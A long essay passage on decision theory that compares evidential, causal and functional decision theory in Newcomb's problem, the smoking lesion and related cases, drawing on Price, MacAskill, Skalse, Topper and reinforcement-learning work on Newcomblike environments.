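| Take the $1,000 | 0.5% of people, who get $1,001,000 | 49.5% of people, who get $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, a good background is a full box, and leaving the $1,000 means taking only one box. In the smoking lesion problem, a good background is freedom from cancer, and leaving the $1,000 means not smoking.

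An EDT agent needs only the numbers in the table. A CDT agent also needs to know that the act does not affect the background, which is true in both problems. If she goes by the whole population, she gives a good background a probability of one half. An FDT agent needs to know whether the background depends on her decision procedure. It does if the predictor models that procedure, but the cancer does not depend on it.

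| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box ($990,000 against $11,000) | Abstain ($990,000 against $11,000) |
| CDT | Both boxes ($501,000 against $500,000) | Smoke ($501,000 against $500,000) |
| FDT | One box ($990,000 against $11,000) | Smoke ($501,000 against $500,000) |

Of the three theories, only FDT treats "contains a predictor" and "contains a common cause" as different kinds of environment, so anyone who sorts environments this way is already using FDT's categories. An evidentialist could class both problems as cases where the act is strong evidence about the background, and a causal decision theorist could class both as cases where the act makes no difference to it.

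Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, even by CDT's standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters to the decision. Before the forecast, a CDT agent would sign a binding contract to take one box, just as she would turn herself into a one-boxer before a brain scan. But she would refuse a contract never to smoke, even before the cancer spreads, because it would not improve her health.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the contracts change the problem by letting the agent act before the forecast. Once she is in front of the boxes, an ordinary causal diagram gives both problems the same shape:

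cancer ← lesion → act

forecast ← state of her brain when scanned → act

In FDT's diagram, the decision procedure takes the place of the brain state, and the agent treats her present deliberation as determining what that procedure outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this kind of dependence can look at first like an ordinary common cause. They and their critics disagree about whether it is something more, so they can't rely on it in a neutral description of the environment.

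The essay *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says that FDT's defenders rely on claims about reality that they rarely state. It considers a blackmail victim who has never thought about blackmail before and already has the threat in her hand. Refusing to pay would have been a good policy, but it is less clear what refusing can do for her now. The essay finds three possible answers:

- Other branches of reality exist, and her refusal spares her from blackmail there.
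- Refusing makes it the case that the blackmailer never threatened her.
- She may be the abstract computation that the blackmailer examined, rather than the person holding the letter.

The essay is sympathetic to such ideas but notes that most people don't accept them immediately. A defender of FDT might say that every decision theory asks agents to imagine things that will not happen. The essay replies that a CDT agent imagines options she could still choose, whereas an FDT agent imagines making her own present situation impossible. It also rules out the explanation that the victim might be in a simulation, since FDT can recommend refusing even when the blackmailer is right only 60% of the time and could not be simulating anyone in detail.

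*Diagnostic Preliminaries to Applying a Decision Theory* (2014) claims more generally that users of any decision theory must assume which features of the situation are free to vary before the theory can give a verdict, and that they must get these assumptions from outside the theory. On this view, a list of payoffs and probabilities never completely describes an environment.

### Whether smoking is bad news

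Evidentialists reply that a lesion can influence a deliberate choice only by changing what the agent wants or believes. If it gives her a craving, or "tickle", she can notice the craving before she chooses.

Suppose she notices the craving and knows that only people with the lesion have it. Her chance of cancer is then 99% whether or not she smokes, so EDT assigns $11,000 to smoking and $10,000 to abstaining. If she notices no craving, and knows that everyone with the lesion has one, the figures are $991,000 and $990,000. EDT recommends smoking in both cases, because the correlation in the table holds across the general public but disappears among people with the craving and among people without it.

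Lewis accepted that this *tickle defence* works for fully rational agents, if being rational includes knowing one's own mind. But he wanted decision theory to advise people who lack such self-knowledge too. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) recounts Paul Horwich's reply that an act can be right given an agent's beliefs even when those beliefs are irrational. If someone refuses to smoke because she has misread what her choice reveals, we can attribute the error to her misreading and keep the decision rule.

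The defence makes the description of an environment depend on how well the agent knows herself, and it may not separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same reasoning can produce a version of EDT that takes both boxes. If the predictor relied on an inclination that the agent can detect in herself, she learns nothing more about the forecast from her choice. This version of EDT again treats the two problems alike, but it takes the $1,000 in both.

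### Two games that look like one

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are describing different games. They call the two-boxer Realist and the one-boxer Fearful. If y is the agent's choice and g is the forecast, then the probability of each combination can be split up in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g | y)

P(y, g) = P(g) × P(y | g)

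Fearful uses the top line. She thinks she controls P(y), the probability of each choice, and that the predictor controls P(g | y), his accuracy. If he is perfect, her best strategy is to take one box with certainty, which pays $1,000,000.

Realist uses the bottom line. She thinks that the predictor controls P(g) and that she controls P(y | g). Because she can't see the forecast, she assumes that her probability of taking both boxes is the same whatever the forecast is. Taking both then pays $1,000 more than taking one, for any P(g).

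Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 99% for each choice, as Fearful assumes, and the agent takes both boxes with a probability of 3/4. Then, by the ordinary rules of probability:

- If the forecast was "both boxes", the chance that she takes both is 99.7%.
- If the forecast was "one box", the chance that she takes both is 2.9%.

Her choice is therefore not independent of the forecast, and Realist's assumption fails. The assumption can hold only if she is certain to make one particular choice. The proof works for any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call the perfect predictor in the usual story a red herring.

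Wolpert and Benford also say that nothing in their analysis depends on when the predictor acts. He could make his "prediction" after the choice, or even watch the agent choose. In that version, Fearful believes that the predictor can see what she does, while Realist believes that she can hide it from him completely, so their beliefs are incompatible. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is not properly posed, and that it has a unique correct answer once someone specifies which game the agent is playing.

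This would suit the environment-relative view very well, since anyone who knew the game could identify the right choice. But Realist is not a typical two-boxer. Lewis, for example, denied only that his choice would *cause* the forecast, which is compatible with the two matching 99% of the time. A follower of CDT can therefore accept all of Fearful's probabilities and still take both boxes.

Wolpert and Benford say they can resolve the paradox without any account of causality, which they regard as a controversial notion. That is the weakness of their solution, because most two-boxers appeal to causality. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, the same two equations describe smoking and cancer, but a smoker can't tell from them which game she is playing. Most people would say she can't control whether she has the lesion, but they know this from the medical story, not from the probabilities.

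### The heated disc

Geometers had a similar difficulty in describing physical space. In 1902 Poincaré imagined a world inside a sphere that is hottest at the centre and gets colder towards the edge. In a flat version, the world is a disc of radius 1, and the temperature and the length of every object are proportional to 1 − r² at a distance r from the centre. A ruler carried halfway to the edge shrinks to 75% of its length at the centre. It shrinks to 19% at 90% of the way and to about 2% at 99%.

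The inhabitants shrink along with their rulers, so they don't notice the shrinking. They can lay a ruler end to end forever without reaching the edge. Poincaré also supposed that light bends as it crosses the disc, so that rays follow the shortest paths as measured by the rulers. When the inhabitants survey a triangle, its angles add up to less than 180 degrees, and they conclude that they live in a hyperbolic plane. An outsider would say that they live on a flat disc, where heat shrinks their rulers and bends their light.

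The two descriptions predict the same result for every measurement the inhabitants could make. Poincaré concluded that experience cannot force anyone to choose one over the other. He thought the choice was a convention, and he expected people to keep using Euclid's geometry because it was the simplest.

Reichenbach argued in the 1920s that words like "straight" and "equally long" describe physical space only after people have adopted a convention tying them to physical things, for instance that light in empty space travels in straight lines. Ordinary heat expands copper more than iron, so a surveyor can detect it and correct for it. But the heat on Poincaré's disc affects every material equally, and nothing can keep it out. Reichenbach called such an influence a *universal force* and proposed always describing the world as if universal forces were zero. Under this rule the disc's inhabitants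 live in a hyperbolic plane, and they can find that out by measuring.

In a 1921 lecture, *Geometry and Experience*, Einstein agreed with Poincaré that, strictly speaking, experiments test only geometry and physics together. A ruler is made of atoms, and physicists with a complete theory would explain its length instead of assuming it. But no such theory existed, so he thought physicists should use ordinary rigid bodies as their standard of length in the meantime.

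He also had evidence that this standard was a good one. It requires that two rods that match once will match whenever they meet again, whatever happened to them in between. The same should be true of clocks, and atoms behave like clocks. Atoms of a given element emit light at the same sharp frequencies whatever their history, which they would not do if their past affected how fast they ran.

Physics escaped the difficulty for practical purposes because physicists share a convention, and rods and atoms behave regularly enough for it to work. Nobody refuted the person who prefers to describe the disc as flat, with heat that affects all materials alike. But she predicts the same instrument readings as everyone else and would build the same bridges, so her choice of words makes little practical difference. Decision theorists could also agree on a convention about what it means for the background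 to depend on an act, but their choice would affect what they do in Newcomb's problem. Those who take "depends" to mean that the act causes the background will take both boxes, while those who take it to mean that the act is evidence about the background will take one.

### A definition of "cause" for people who have to choose

Price proposes a convention of this kind. On his view, B causally depends on A if an ideal expert advising someone on whether to do A would give B a different probability on the supposition that she does A. Causal facts are then facts about which evidence matters from the standpoint of someone making a choice. Price's view allows that there were causes before there were people. He compares it with Lewis's account of chance, on which atoms had chances of decaying long before anyone had beliefs, even though we can explain what a chance is only by saying how it should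 guide belief.

The comparison with chance also gives him an argument against Lewis. Suppose God lets you bet on a fair coin and pays $100 for a correct bet on heads or $50 for a correct bet on tails. Heads is the better bet. Satan, who is just as truthful and has a crystal ball, then tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Given this information, betting on heads is worth $1 on average and betting on tails is worth $49.50.

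Lewis thought that someone with reliable news from the future should believe the news and set aside the chances. Price therefore changes the prizes, so that an opaque box will hold $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails tonight, and a transparent box holds $1,000. According to the crystal ball, the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99% of those who take both.

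Nobody can influence a fair coin by choosing boxes, so CDT recommends taking both. Price argues that this recommendation fits badly with Lewis's advice to trust the crystal ball. A two-boxer can reply that in this case, unlike the original bets, a person who takes one box would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. Price denies this because, on his definition, the coin depends on her choice, so it would probably have landed heads if she had taken both boxes.

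The definition seems to give absurd results in the smoking lesion, where it might imply that people can rid themselves of a lesion by not smoking. Price avoids this by arguing that someone who is still deciding can't treat her act as tied to anything she could already know about, because she could find out what it was and then do the opposite. He concludes that she should ignore any correlation that would vanish if a random device chose for her.

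This suggests an experiment in which people are assigned by lot to smoke or to abstain. Those who abstain will have the lesion as often as those who smoke, so the correlation disappears and the agent should smoke. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on the predictor. If he somehow perceives the future, he will foresee what the lottery makes people do. The correlation then remains, and Price recommends taking one box. But a predictor who relies on psychology can't foresee the outcome of a lottery, so the correlation disappears and Price recommends taking both boxes.

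Price and the defenders of FDT therefore both distinguish kinds of environment, but they draw the boundary in different places.

| What the background depends on | FDT's advice | Advice under Price's test |
|---|---|---|
| A lesion | Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 |
| A predictor who models the agent's reasoning | Leave it | Take it |
| A copy in another room | Leave it | Take it |

Price does not discuss copies, but the last row follows from his experiment, since two prisoners whose choices come from separate lotteries will match only half the time. In Greene's experiment, the experimenter varies theories instead of acts, and the same psychological predictor can again count as an environment that favours leaving the $1,000. So even people who agree to sort environments by experiment have to decide what the experimenter should vary.

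Price acknowledges that the experiment also has practical limits. Nobody can be certain that a device is truly random, and the device may disturb what it is supposed to measure. In Nozick's original story, the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random.

A two-boxer will object that Price has merely changed the meaning of "cause". He lets her keep the old meaning but asks why causation in that sense should guide anyone's choices. She is likely to answer that a choice can make things better only by affecting them. Price would reply that she is assuming what she needs to show. An evidentialist who says that people should choose the act that gives them the best news is open to the same reply. Reichenbach's rule about universal forces didn't require any surveyor to act differently, whereas Price's definition requires some two-boxers to give up $1,000.

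### Eight meanings of "does better"

Even if everyone agreed on a description of the environment, they would still need a way to judge which theory does best under it. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things someone might mean by calling one theory better than another.

1. If a miracle overrode an agent's nature at the moment of choice, she would get more by acting as the theory recommends.
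2. Actual agents who tend to make the choices that the theory favours get more.
3. Actual agents who adopt or apply the theory get more.
4. If a miracle altered an agent's nature when it was first formed, so that she acted more as the theory recommends, she would get more.
5. If such a miracle made her apply the theory, she would get more.
6. Agents whose nature inclines them to adopt the theory, once they consider it, get more.
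7. Programmers who write agents that reason towards a certain choice produce agents that get more.
8. Programmers who accept the theory produce agents that get more.

The essay uses a joke to argue for distrusting intuitions about what an agent should choose. "Floating Decision Theory" is the same as CDT except that its advice to people who fall off the Empire State Building is to float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but nobody counts this in the theory's favour, because a falling person can't float. According to the essay, an agent whose choice is predictable can't choose differently either, so we need to say what we are imagining when we ask how she would have done if she had. A commenter objected that floating would be the right choice if it really were an option, and that a decision theory isn't defective because people never get the chance to follow some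 of its advice.

An invented population shows how much depends on the measure. A thousand machines play Newcomb's problem against a predictor who is right about 99% of the machines of each kind. Half of them take one box and half take both, so half of the opaque boxes are full. Half of the machines accept CDT and half accept EDT, but their theories don't line up neatly with what they do:

- Of the machines that accept CDT, 400 heard about the game early and bound themselves to take one box before the predictor examined them, as CDT advises. The other 100 heard too late and take both.
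- Of the machines that accept EDT, 100 take one box. The other 400 heard too late to bind themselves and know their own inclinations so well that their choice tells them nothing new, so they take both.

| What we compare | EDT | CDT | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two acts, with each box's contents held fixed | $500,000 | $501,000 | CDT by $1,000 |
| Machines that take one box and machines that take both | $990,000 | $11,000 | EDT by $979,000 |
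| Machines that accept each theory | $206,800 | $794,200 | CDT by $587,400 |
| New machines by designers who accept each theory | $990,000 | $990,000 | Neither |

The designers do equally well because the predictor hasn't yet examined the machine they are building, so under either theory they should build one that takes one box.

The comparison by accepted theory looks unfair to EDT, because most of the machines that accept CDT heard about the game in time to prepare for it. An experimenter could remove that advantage by assigning theories at random, which is the fifth meaning on the list, but the result then depends on when she assigns them. Suppose that the machines have no chance to bind themselves and that those given EDT take one box. EDT wins by $979,000 if she assigns the theories before the predictor examines the machines, and CDT wins by $1,000 if she assigns them afterwards.

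Comparing how people fare according to what they actually do is a simple measure of fit, but it is hard to use in every environment, as a defender of matching theories to environments might hope to do. In the smoking lesion problem, this measure gives abstainers $990,000 and smokers $11,000, yet hardly anyone thinks this is a reason not to smoke.

When Yudkowsky and Soares say that EDT does worse in the smoking lesion, they are making a different comparison, based on how much an agent could expect on average from facing a problem repeatedly. If following a theory has no effect on who has the lesion, then half of each theory's followers have it. Followers of EDT abstain and average $500,000, while followers of CDT and FDT smoke and average $501,000. (The correlation in the original table can't hold among followers of EDT, because all of them abstain and half have the lesion.) If an agent faces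 Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion, the expected totals are $1,491,000 for FDT, $1,490,000 for EDT and $512,000 for CDT.

This measure treats both problems consistently, and it gives FDT the best result. But it lets the contents of the opaque box vary with the theory, and two-boxers think a fair comparison has to hold them fixed. The measure also needs a restriction on which environments count. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, which does very well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow it. They answer that the rule does badly in most other problems, and that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for their theory. But two-boxers can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too.

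### Performance as the thing in dispute

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) think this problem affects every attempt to choose a decision theory by its results. They were responding to colleagues in AI safety who say that one can choose between CDT, EDT and newer theories by seeing which gets the most utility. They argue that performance gives very little guidance, because a measure of it either allows a very wide range of beliefs and decisions to count as rational or replaces what the agent ultimately cares about with another objective, which needs further assumptions to justify it.

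One measure that allows too much is the advice never to choose an option that is certain to be worse than another. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that people who use ranges of probabilities can follow it, although ordinary expected utility theory requires exact probabilities. Another common suggestion is to use the methods that have worked well so far. A commenter who knew Clifton and DiGiovanni's work explained that this assumes the future will resemble the past in the relevant respects, and that defending this assumption by pointing to past success is circular.

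According to a reply in the discussion under *Winning isn't enough*, people can't choose a decision theory by asking which performs best, because the question is what it means to perform better under uncertainty. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers compare acts and one-boxers compare groups of people, so each side can show that its theory performs best by its own standard.

Another commenter defended the appeal to winning. In cases like the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent's way of choosing can affect whether she ever faces the choice, so the commenter thought agents should ask which possibilities are real, and then whether they win in those. This reasonably explains why FDT's defenders care about results, but it doesn't make the measure neutral, because a two-boxer who can see the million in front of her will say she already knows which possibility is real.

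Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people also need principles that don't rest on performance. For beliefs, they suggest the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, and Occam's razor, which favours simpler explanations. For decisions, the corresponding principle might be that only the effects of an act count in its favour, or that its value as news counts too. Adopting either of these already means taking a side between CDT and EDT.

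Proponents of the environment-relative view can still make claims that everyone could check, provided that each claim names its measure. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one-boxing theories earn more when we assign theories before the forecast, and taking both boxes earns more when we hold the contents fixed. One-boxers and two-boxers accept both claims. A table of such claims would help a designer who already knew which measure she cared about, but an agent in front of the boxes would find both claims in it and need some further reason to act on one of them.

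## Unknown, mixed and hostile environments

An agent who has settled on a measure of success can match a theory to her environment only if she knows which environment she is in, and people rarely do. Someone facing Newcomb's problem, for example, may suspect that the predictor is a hoax. A surveyor who is unsure how curved a region is can work out what each geometry predicts and weight the predictions by how probable each geometry is. Followers of Euclid and Lobachevsky would do this calculation the same way, but one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about how to calculate the expected value of a choice under uncertainty.

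### A forecast or a coin toss

Let e be the probability that a predictor with an accuracy of 99% filled the opaque box in the usual way. Otherwise, somebody tossed a fair coin and put in the $1,000,000 if it landed heads. The two policies earn on average:

One box: 990,000e + 500,000(1 − e) = 500,000 + 490,000e

Both boxes: 11,000e + 501,000(1 − e) = 501,000 − 490,000e

One-boxing is the better policy when 980,000e is greater than 1,000, or when e is greater than about 0.00102.

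| Chance of a predictor | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.001 | $500,490 | $500,510 |
| 0.01 | $504,900 | $496,100 |
| 0.5 | $745,000 | $256,000 |
| 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The same figures apply to EDT, and to FDT if the predictor would have modelled the agent's procedure. If she would have relied on an accompanying trait instead, EDT's recommendations stay the same, but FDT recommends taking both boxes at every value of e. CDT always recommends taking both boxes, however the predictor works.

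A defender of matching theories to environments needs a rule for such cases. A good rule would consider both how likely each environment is and how much is at stake in it. One-boxing gains $979,000 if there is a predictor and loses $1,000 if there isn't, so it has the higher average whenever e is above 0.00102, the same threshold as before. Doing whatever suits the more likely environment can be much worse. If e is 0.4, a coin toss is more likely than a forecast, and all three theories recommend taking both boxes after a coin toss, even though taking both averages $305,000 and taking one averages $696,000.

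The defender could also treat the mixture as an environment and ask which theory's followers do best in it. Either way, her one rule for every situation is to choose the policy with the best average result, given her beliefs about where she is. That is very close to the single general theory that her view was supposed to replace.

Not everyone will want to find out which environment they are in. Suppose that, before choosing, an agent can pay to learn whether a predictor or a coin filled the box. If she goes by average payoffs and e, the probability that it was the predictor, is above the threshold, she will take one box without the information. Learning that it was the coin would lead her to take both boxes and gain $1,000, so the information is worth $1,000 × (1 − e) to her. It is worth nothing to a follower of CDT, who will take both boxes whatever she learns.

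### Doubts about the theory itself

An agent might know exactly how the box came to be filled and still be unsure whether EDT or CDT is right. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, proposes treating this doubt much as decision theorists treat any other. The agent gives each theory a credence, which is her probability that it is correct, and then calculates:

meta expected value of A = sum over all theories of (credence in the theory) × (value the theory gives A)

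The theories' values have to be on the same scale, and putting them on one is often a problem when people are uncertain between moral theories. MacAskill thinks this problem is less serious here, because EDT and CDT assign the same values in all the ordinary cases where they agree, and those cases can fix a common scale.

Let c be the agent's credence in EDT and 1 − c its credence in CDT. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, EDT favours taking one box by $979,000 and CDT favours taking both by $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher meta expected value when 979,000c > 1,000(1 − c), which means c must be greater than about 0.00102. The threshold is the same as in the mixed case because the margins are the same, but c and e measure different things. For example, finding a coin on the floor would be evidence about e, while reading Lewis might change c.

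MacAskill's evidence is that people's judgments change with the stakes, as Nozick had noticed. Suppose the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. MacAskill thinks one should clearly leave the gum. In a second case, the transparent box holds a wish that would save a million children, and the opaque box holds another such wish and a stick of gum if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Here he thinks one should clearly take both boxes. EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases and CDT recommends two-boxing, but the stakes in the first case are enormous according to EDT and tiny according to CDT, and the reverse is true in the second. If an agent faces both pairs of boxes at once, the proposal recommends taking one box from the first pair and both from the second, a combination that is mistaken according to both theories.

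MacAskill finds the same pattern in other cases. Suppose the lesion makes people burst into flames on their thirty-fifth birthday, and a woman on the eve of hers only slightly wants a cigarette. He judges that she shouldn't smoke, although smoking wouldn't cause the fire. In a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul is almost sure he isn't one, but he also thinks only a psychopath would press it. CDT recommends pressing the button, but most people think he shouldn't. If Paul has only hours to live and the button would also kill the infant Hitler, MacAskill thinks he should press it.

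Another explanation is that people never quite believe the stories. Someone who imagines the million children may suspect that leaving the gum causes the wish to appear, and even a slight suspicion would lead CDT to recommend one-boxing. MacAskill replies that he would still take one box if ten thousand children's lives were at stake in place of the gum. CDT would agree only if he gave the suspicion a probability above about 1%. A person could easily have that much doubt about a story with an infallible predictor, so his judgment does not clearly separate uncertainty about the theory from uncertainty about the environment.

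The proposal also implies that an inclination to one-box in the standard Newcomb problem is only weak evidence for EDT, because the stakes are so uneven that even someone nearly certain of CDT should take one box. MacAskill suggests a fairer test, with an infallible predictor, $10 in the transparent box and possibly $20 in the opaque one, so that each theory favours its choice by $10. MacAskill, who used to consider himself a firm one-boxer, feels almost no inclination to take one box in this case.

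But the dispute between EDT and CDT reappears when an agent is unsure which theory is right. An agent called Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. She takes people's behaviour as evidence about which theory is right, and she considers herself typical. Taking one box will raise her credence in EDT to 52%, while taking both will raise her credence in CDT to 60%. The values below are in millions of lives.

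| | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 2 | 2 |
| Both boxes | 1 | 3 |

With Sophie's present credences, taking both boxes is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, slightly less than the 2 for taking one. With the credences she would have after taking both, it is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. A causal meta theory uses the first figure, since her choice can't affect which theory is true, and so recommends one box. An evidential meta theory uses the second and recommends both. Since Sophie is almost certain that two-boxers save one million lives and one-boxers two million, the evidential version foreseeably saves fewer lives. MacAskill counts this against the evidentialists' argument from riches.

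Sophie could also be uncertain about the meta theories, and would then need a further theory to handle that uncertainty. MacAskill constructs a case in which the recommendation switches between two options from each level to the next, forever. He accepts that there is no fact here about which option is most rational. He thinks such cases are rare, because the theories at some level will usually agree.

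His proposal is of limited use to the environment-relative view. A credence in EDT is a probability that EDT is correct, but on this view EDT is correct in some environments and not in others. An agent who is certain of this view and knows her environment already knows which theory is correct there. The proposal also makes no difference to anyone who is certain of CDT. And a two-boxer may find it suspicious that a credence of about one in a thousand in EDT would be enough to favour one-boxing.

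### A problem for every theory

So far, agents who follow FDT have done at least as well on average as those who follow any other theory, except where someone punishes them for their theory. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes a problem in which they do worse without such punishment, and a version of it exists for every theory. The agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The organiser picks a decision theory and works out what it permits in this problem. She puts $2,000 in the opaque box if the theory forbids taking it, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent knows all this.

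Suppose the organiser picks FDT. The opaque box would be empty if FDT permitted taking it, so an FDT agent takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. The opaque box therefore holds $2,000, and an agent whose theory recommends taking it gets twice as much. If FDT did permit taking the opaque box, followers who took it would get nothing, and an agent whose theory recommends the transparent box would do better. The same is true if FDT permitted taking either box, so merely following FDT would not guarantee the $1,000.

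The usual complaints about Newcomb's problem don't apply here. Everyone finds the same boxes with the same contents, so two-boxers can't object that a one-boxer has more money in front of her. The organiser doesn't need to predict anybody and can prepare the boxes without knowing who will choose. She only has to work out what the theory recommends, which its followers must be able to do anyway.

Skalse considers several replies. One is that followers of different theories don't face the same problem. He distinguishes three ways in which two situations can be the same:

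- They are physically equivalent if the same acts lead to the same results.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents give every proposition the same probability.

Unlike followers of other theories, an FDT agent who knows which theory she follows expects the opaque box to be empty if she takes it. Their situations are therefore not epistemically equivalent, though they are physically and experientially equivalent. If a fair comparison requires all three kinds of equivalence, the counterexample fails. But that requirement also rules out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, since a one-boxer and a two-boxer who know their own theories expect to find different things in the opaque box. Ahmed's objection to Wells had the same consequence.

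Another reply is that FDT is right to recommend the transparent box even though another agent leaves with more, because FDT's followers would get nothing if it recommended the other box. Skalse finds this plausible too. But the agent who took the $2,000 surely wasn't wrong either, so what is rational would have to depend on which theory a person already follows. He suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

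### What counts as a fair problem

In his critique of FDT, MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's standard for comparing theories, "amount of utility achieved", is underspecified. They apply it only to fair problems, in which only what an agent does or would do affects the outcome. Greene, who makes a similar restriction, compares a demon who kills followers of CDT to someone who poisons every patient taking a particular flu drug. The patients' deaths would not be evidence about the drug.

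Skalse argues that his problem isn't unfair in this way, because what the agent gets depends only on the box she takes. A defender of FDT can reply that, as FDT understands dependence, the contents of the opaque box depend only on what FDT agents decide. If an FDT agent's procedure returned "opaque", she would get nothing, but other agents who make the same choice get $2,000. The outcome therefore depends on something besides the choice, which makes the problem unfair. A causal decision theorist holds the contents fixed and finds that everyone who makes the same choice gets the same amount. Schwarz objected that the definition of fairness assumes FDT's own understanding of "depends", and this case supports him, since the two sides can't agree on whether the problem is fair.

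Even among fair problems, no policy does best in every environment. For any policy, there could be a paymaster who gives an agent $1 each day she follows it and nothing after she first departs from it. This problem is fair because the payments depend only on her behaviour, and no other policy can earn more in it. So if every environment counts, each policy is unbeaten in at least one, and ranking policies overall requires deciding how much each environment counts, for instance by giving each a probability.

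Unlike Skalse's argument, this one depends on the agent's ignorance. An agent who knows which policy the paymaster rewards can adopt it, and should do so according to a theory that takes a correct description of the environment as an input. The argument would also justify too many rules if it were used to support the environment-relative view. Always choosing the option whose name comes first in the alphabet is also unbeaten in some environment, and nobody wants to call that rule right for that environment.

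An agent can do better if her mistakes are not permanent. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) considers environments in which the best long-run average remains achievable after any finite sequence of actions. For any list of such environments, even an infinite one, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average in each. The agent can explore until she knows which environment she is in and still achieve that average. Mistakes can be permanent in the paymaster's environments, and in one where a predictor leaves the box empty forever after seeing someone take both. An agent who faces Newcomb's problem only once also has no time to explore.

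Other agents make an environment harder to learn. The 2016 thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes agents who know the rules of a repeated game but not how the others will play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved that such agents end up close to an equilibrium, in which no agent could gain much by changing only her own policy, if each starts by giving some probability to the policies the others actually follow. This condition is hard to meet because the others are also learning, so the policies each agent considers must include those of learners like herself. The thesis constructs a class of policies large enough to meet it. In such an equilibrium, however, each agent evaluates a change in her own policy while holding the others' policies fixed, and a one-boxer would object to doing this when the other agent is her copy.

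Researchers who test software agents have to choose explicitly how much weight to give each environment. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes running an agent through a set of environments that can simulate it and respond to what it would do, then using its average score to estimate its ability to reflect on itself. That average depends on which environments are included, so a set made up mostly of predictors would favour different agents from a set made up mostly of choices like whether to carry an umbrella when it might rain.

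### Selection among followers of theories

One could settle the weighting by having followers of different theories compete in a population and seeing whose numbers grow. Topper simulated this in 2020 with three games. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 10 and leaves the cooperator 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who stood in for CDT. In each generation, each agent met 100 random partners. The program then copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and changed the type of 0.1% at random. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied and less likely to be removed.

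Before each game, an agent received a signal of its partner's type, which was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated if the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation, FDT agents scored 6.8 on average, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT agents later came to dominate the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, cooperation was never worthwhile for FDT agents, so they always defected and did as well as the defectors. They needed an accuracy of about 65% to take over.

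The success of FDT agents also depended on how common they were. When defectors made up about nine tenths of the starting population, FDT agents were too rare to trust a signal that they had met another FDT agent, so they defected. The proportions then stayed about the same unless there was mutation, in which case FDT agents slowly became more common, started cooperating when the two types were roughly equal in number, and then took over.

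In the second game, agents faced the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10,000 and $1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT agents average $9,910 and CDT agents $1,100, and FDT spread quickly even when the whole population began with CDT. Topper then chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, and FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. When the predictor is too unreliable or the prizes are too close in value, an FDT agent also takes both boxes, so neither type has an advantage.

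In the third game, everyone tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents assumed that other FDT agents would guess as they did, and they made up about 78% of the population by the end. But the CDT agents ignored one another when estimating the average. CDT doesn't require this, and Topper concedes that their reasoning was rather shallow.

The simulation shows a single rule adapting to different environments, cooperating or defecting according to the strength of the signal and the make-up of the population. It is weaker evidence that the rule has to be FDT. Topper left out EDT because of its problems and its unpopularity, although EDT agents who recognised one another would also cooperate. Skyrms had already shown, without any decision theory, that cooperation can spread when cooperators tend to meet, which is close to the result of the first game.

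Topper also assumed that no type can fake its signal. In a population of FDT agents, a mutant that always defects but gives off the signal of an FDT agent would get cooperation from 90% of its partners. It would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, while the FDT agents average 6.7 against one another, so such mutants would spread at first. If the FDT agents noticed, they would trust the signal less and eventually stop cooperating. A hostile environment of this kind could therefore remove their advantage.

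### What learners settle on

In Topper's simulation, an agent keeps its theory for life unless a mutation changes it. A reinforcement learner instead adjusts its behaviour according to its rewards. Many such learners estimate the average reward for each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) asked which policies such learners can settle on when the environment responds to their policy as well as to their acts.

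In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold 10, and taking both boxes adds 5. The predictor knows the learner's policy but not which action it will take next. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, regardless of what the learner then does.

| Chance of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from both | Average of the whole policy |
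|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
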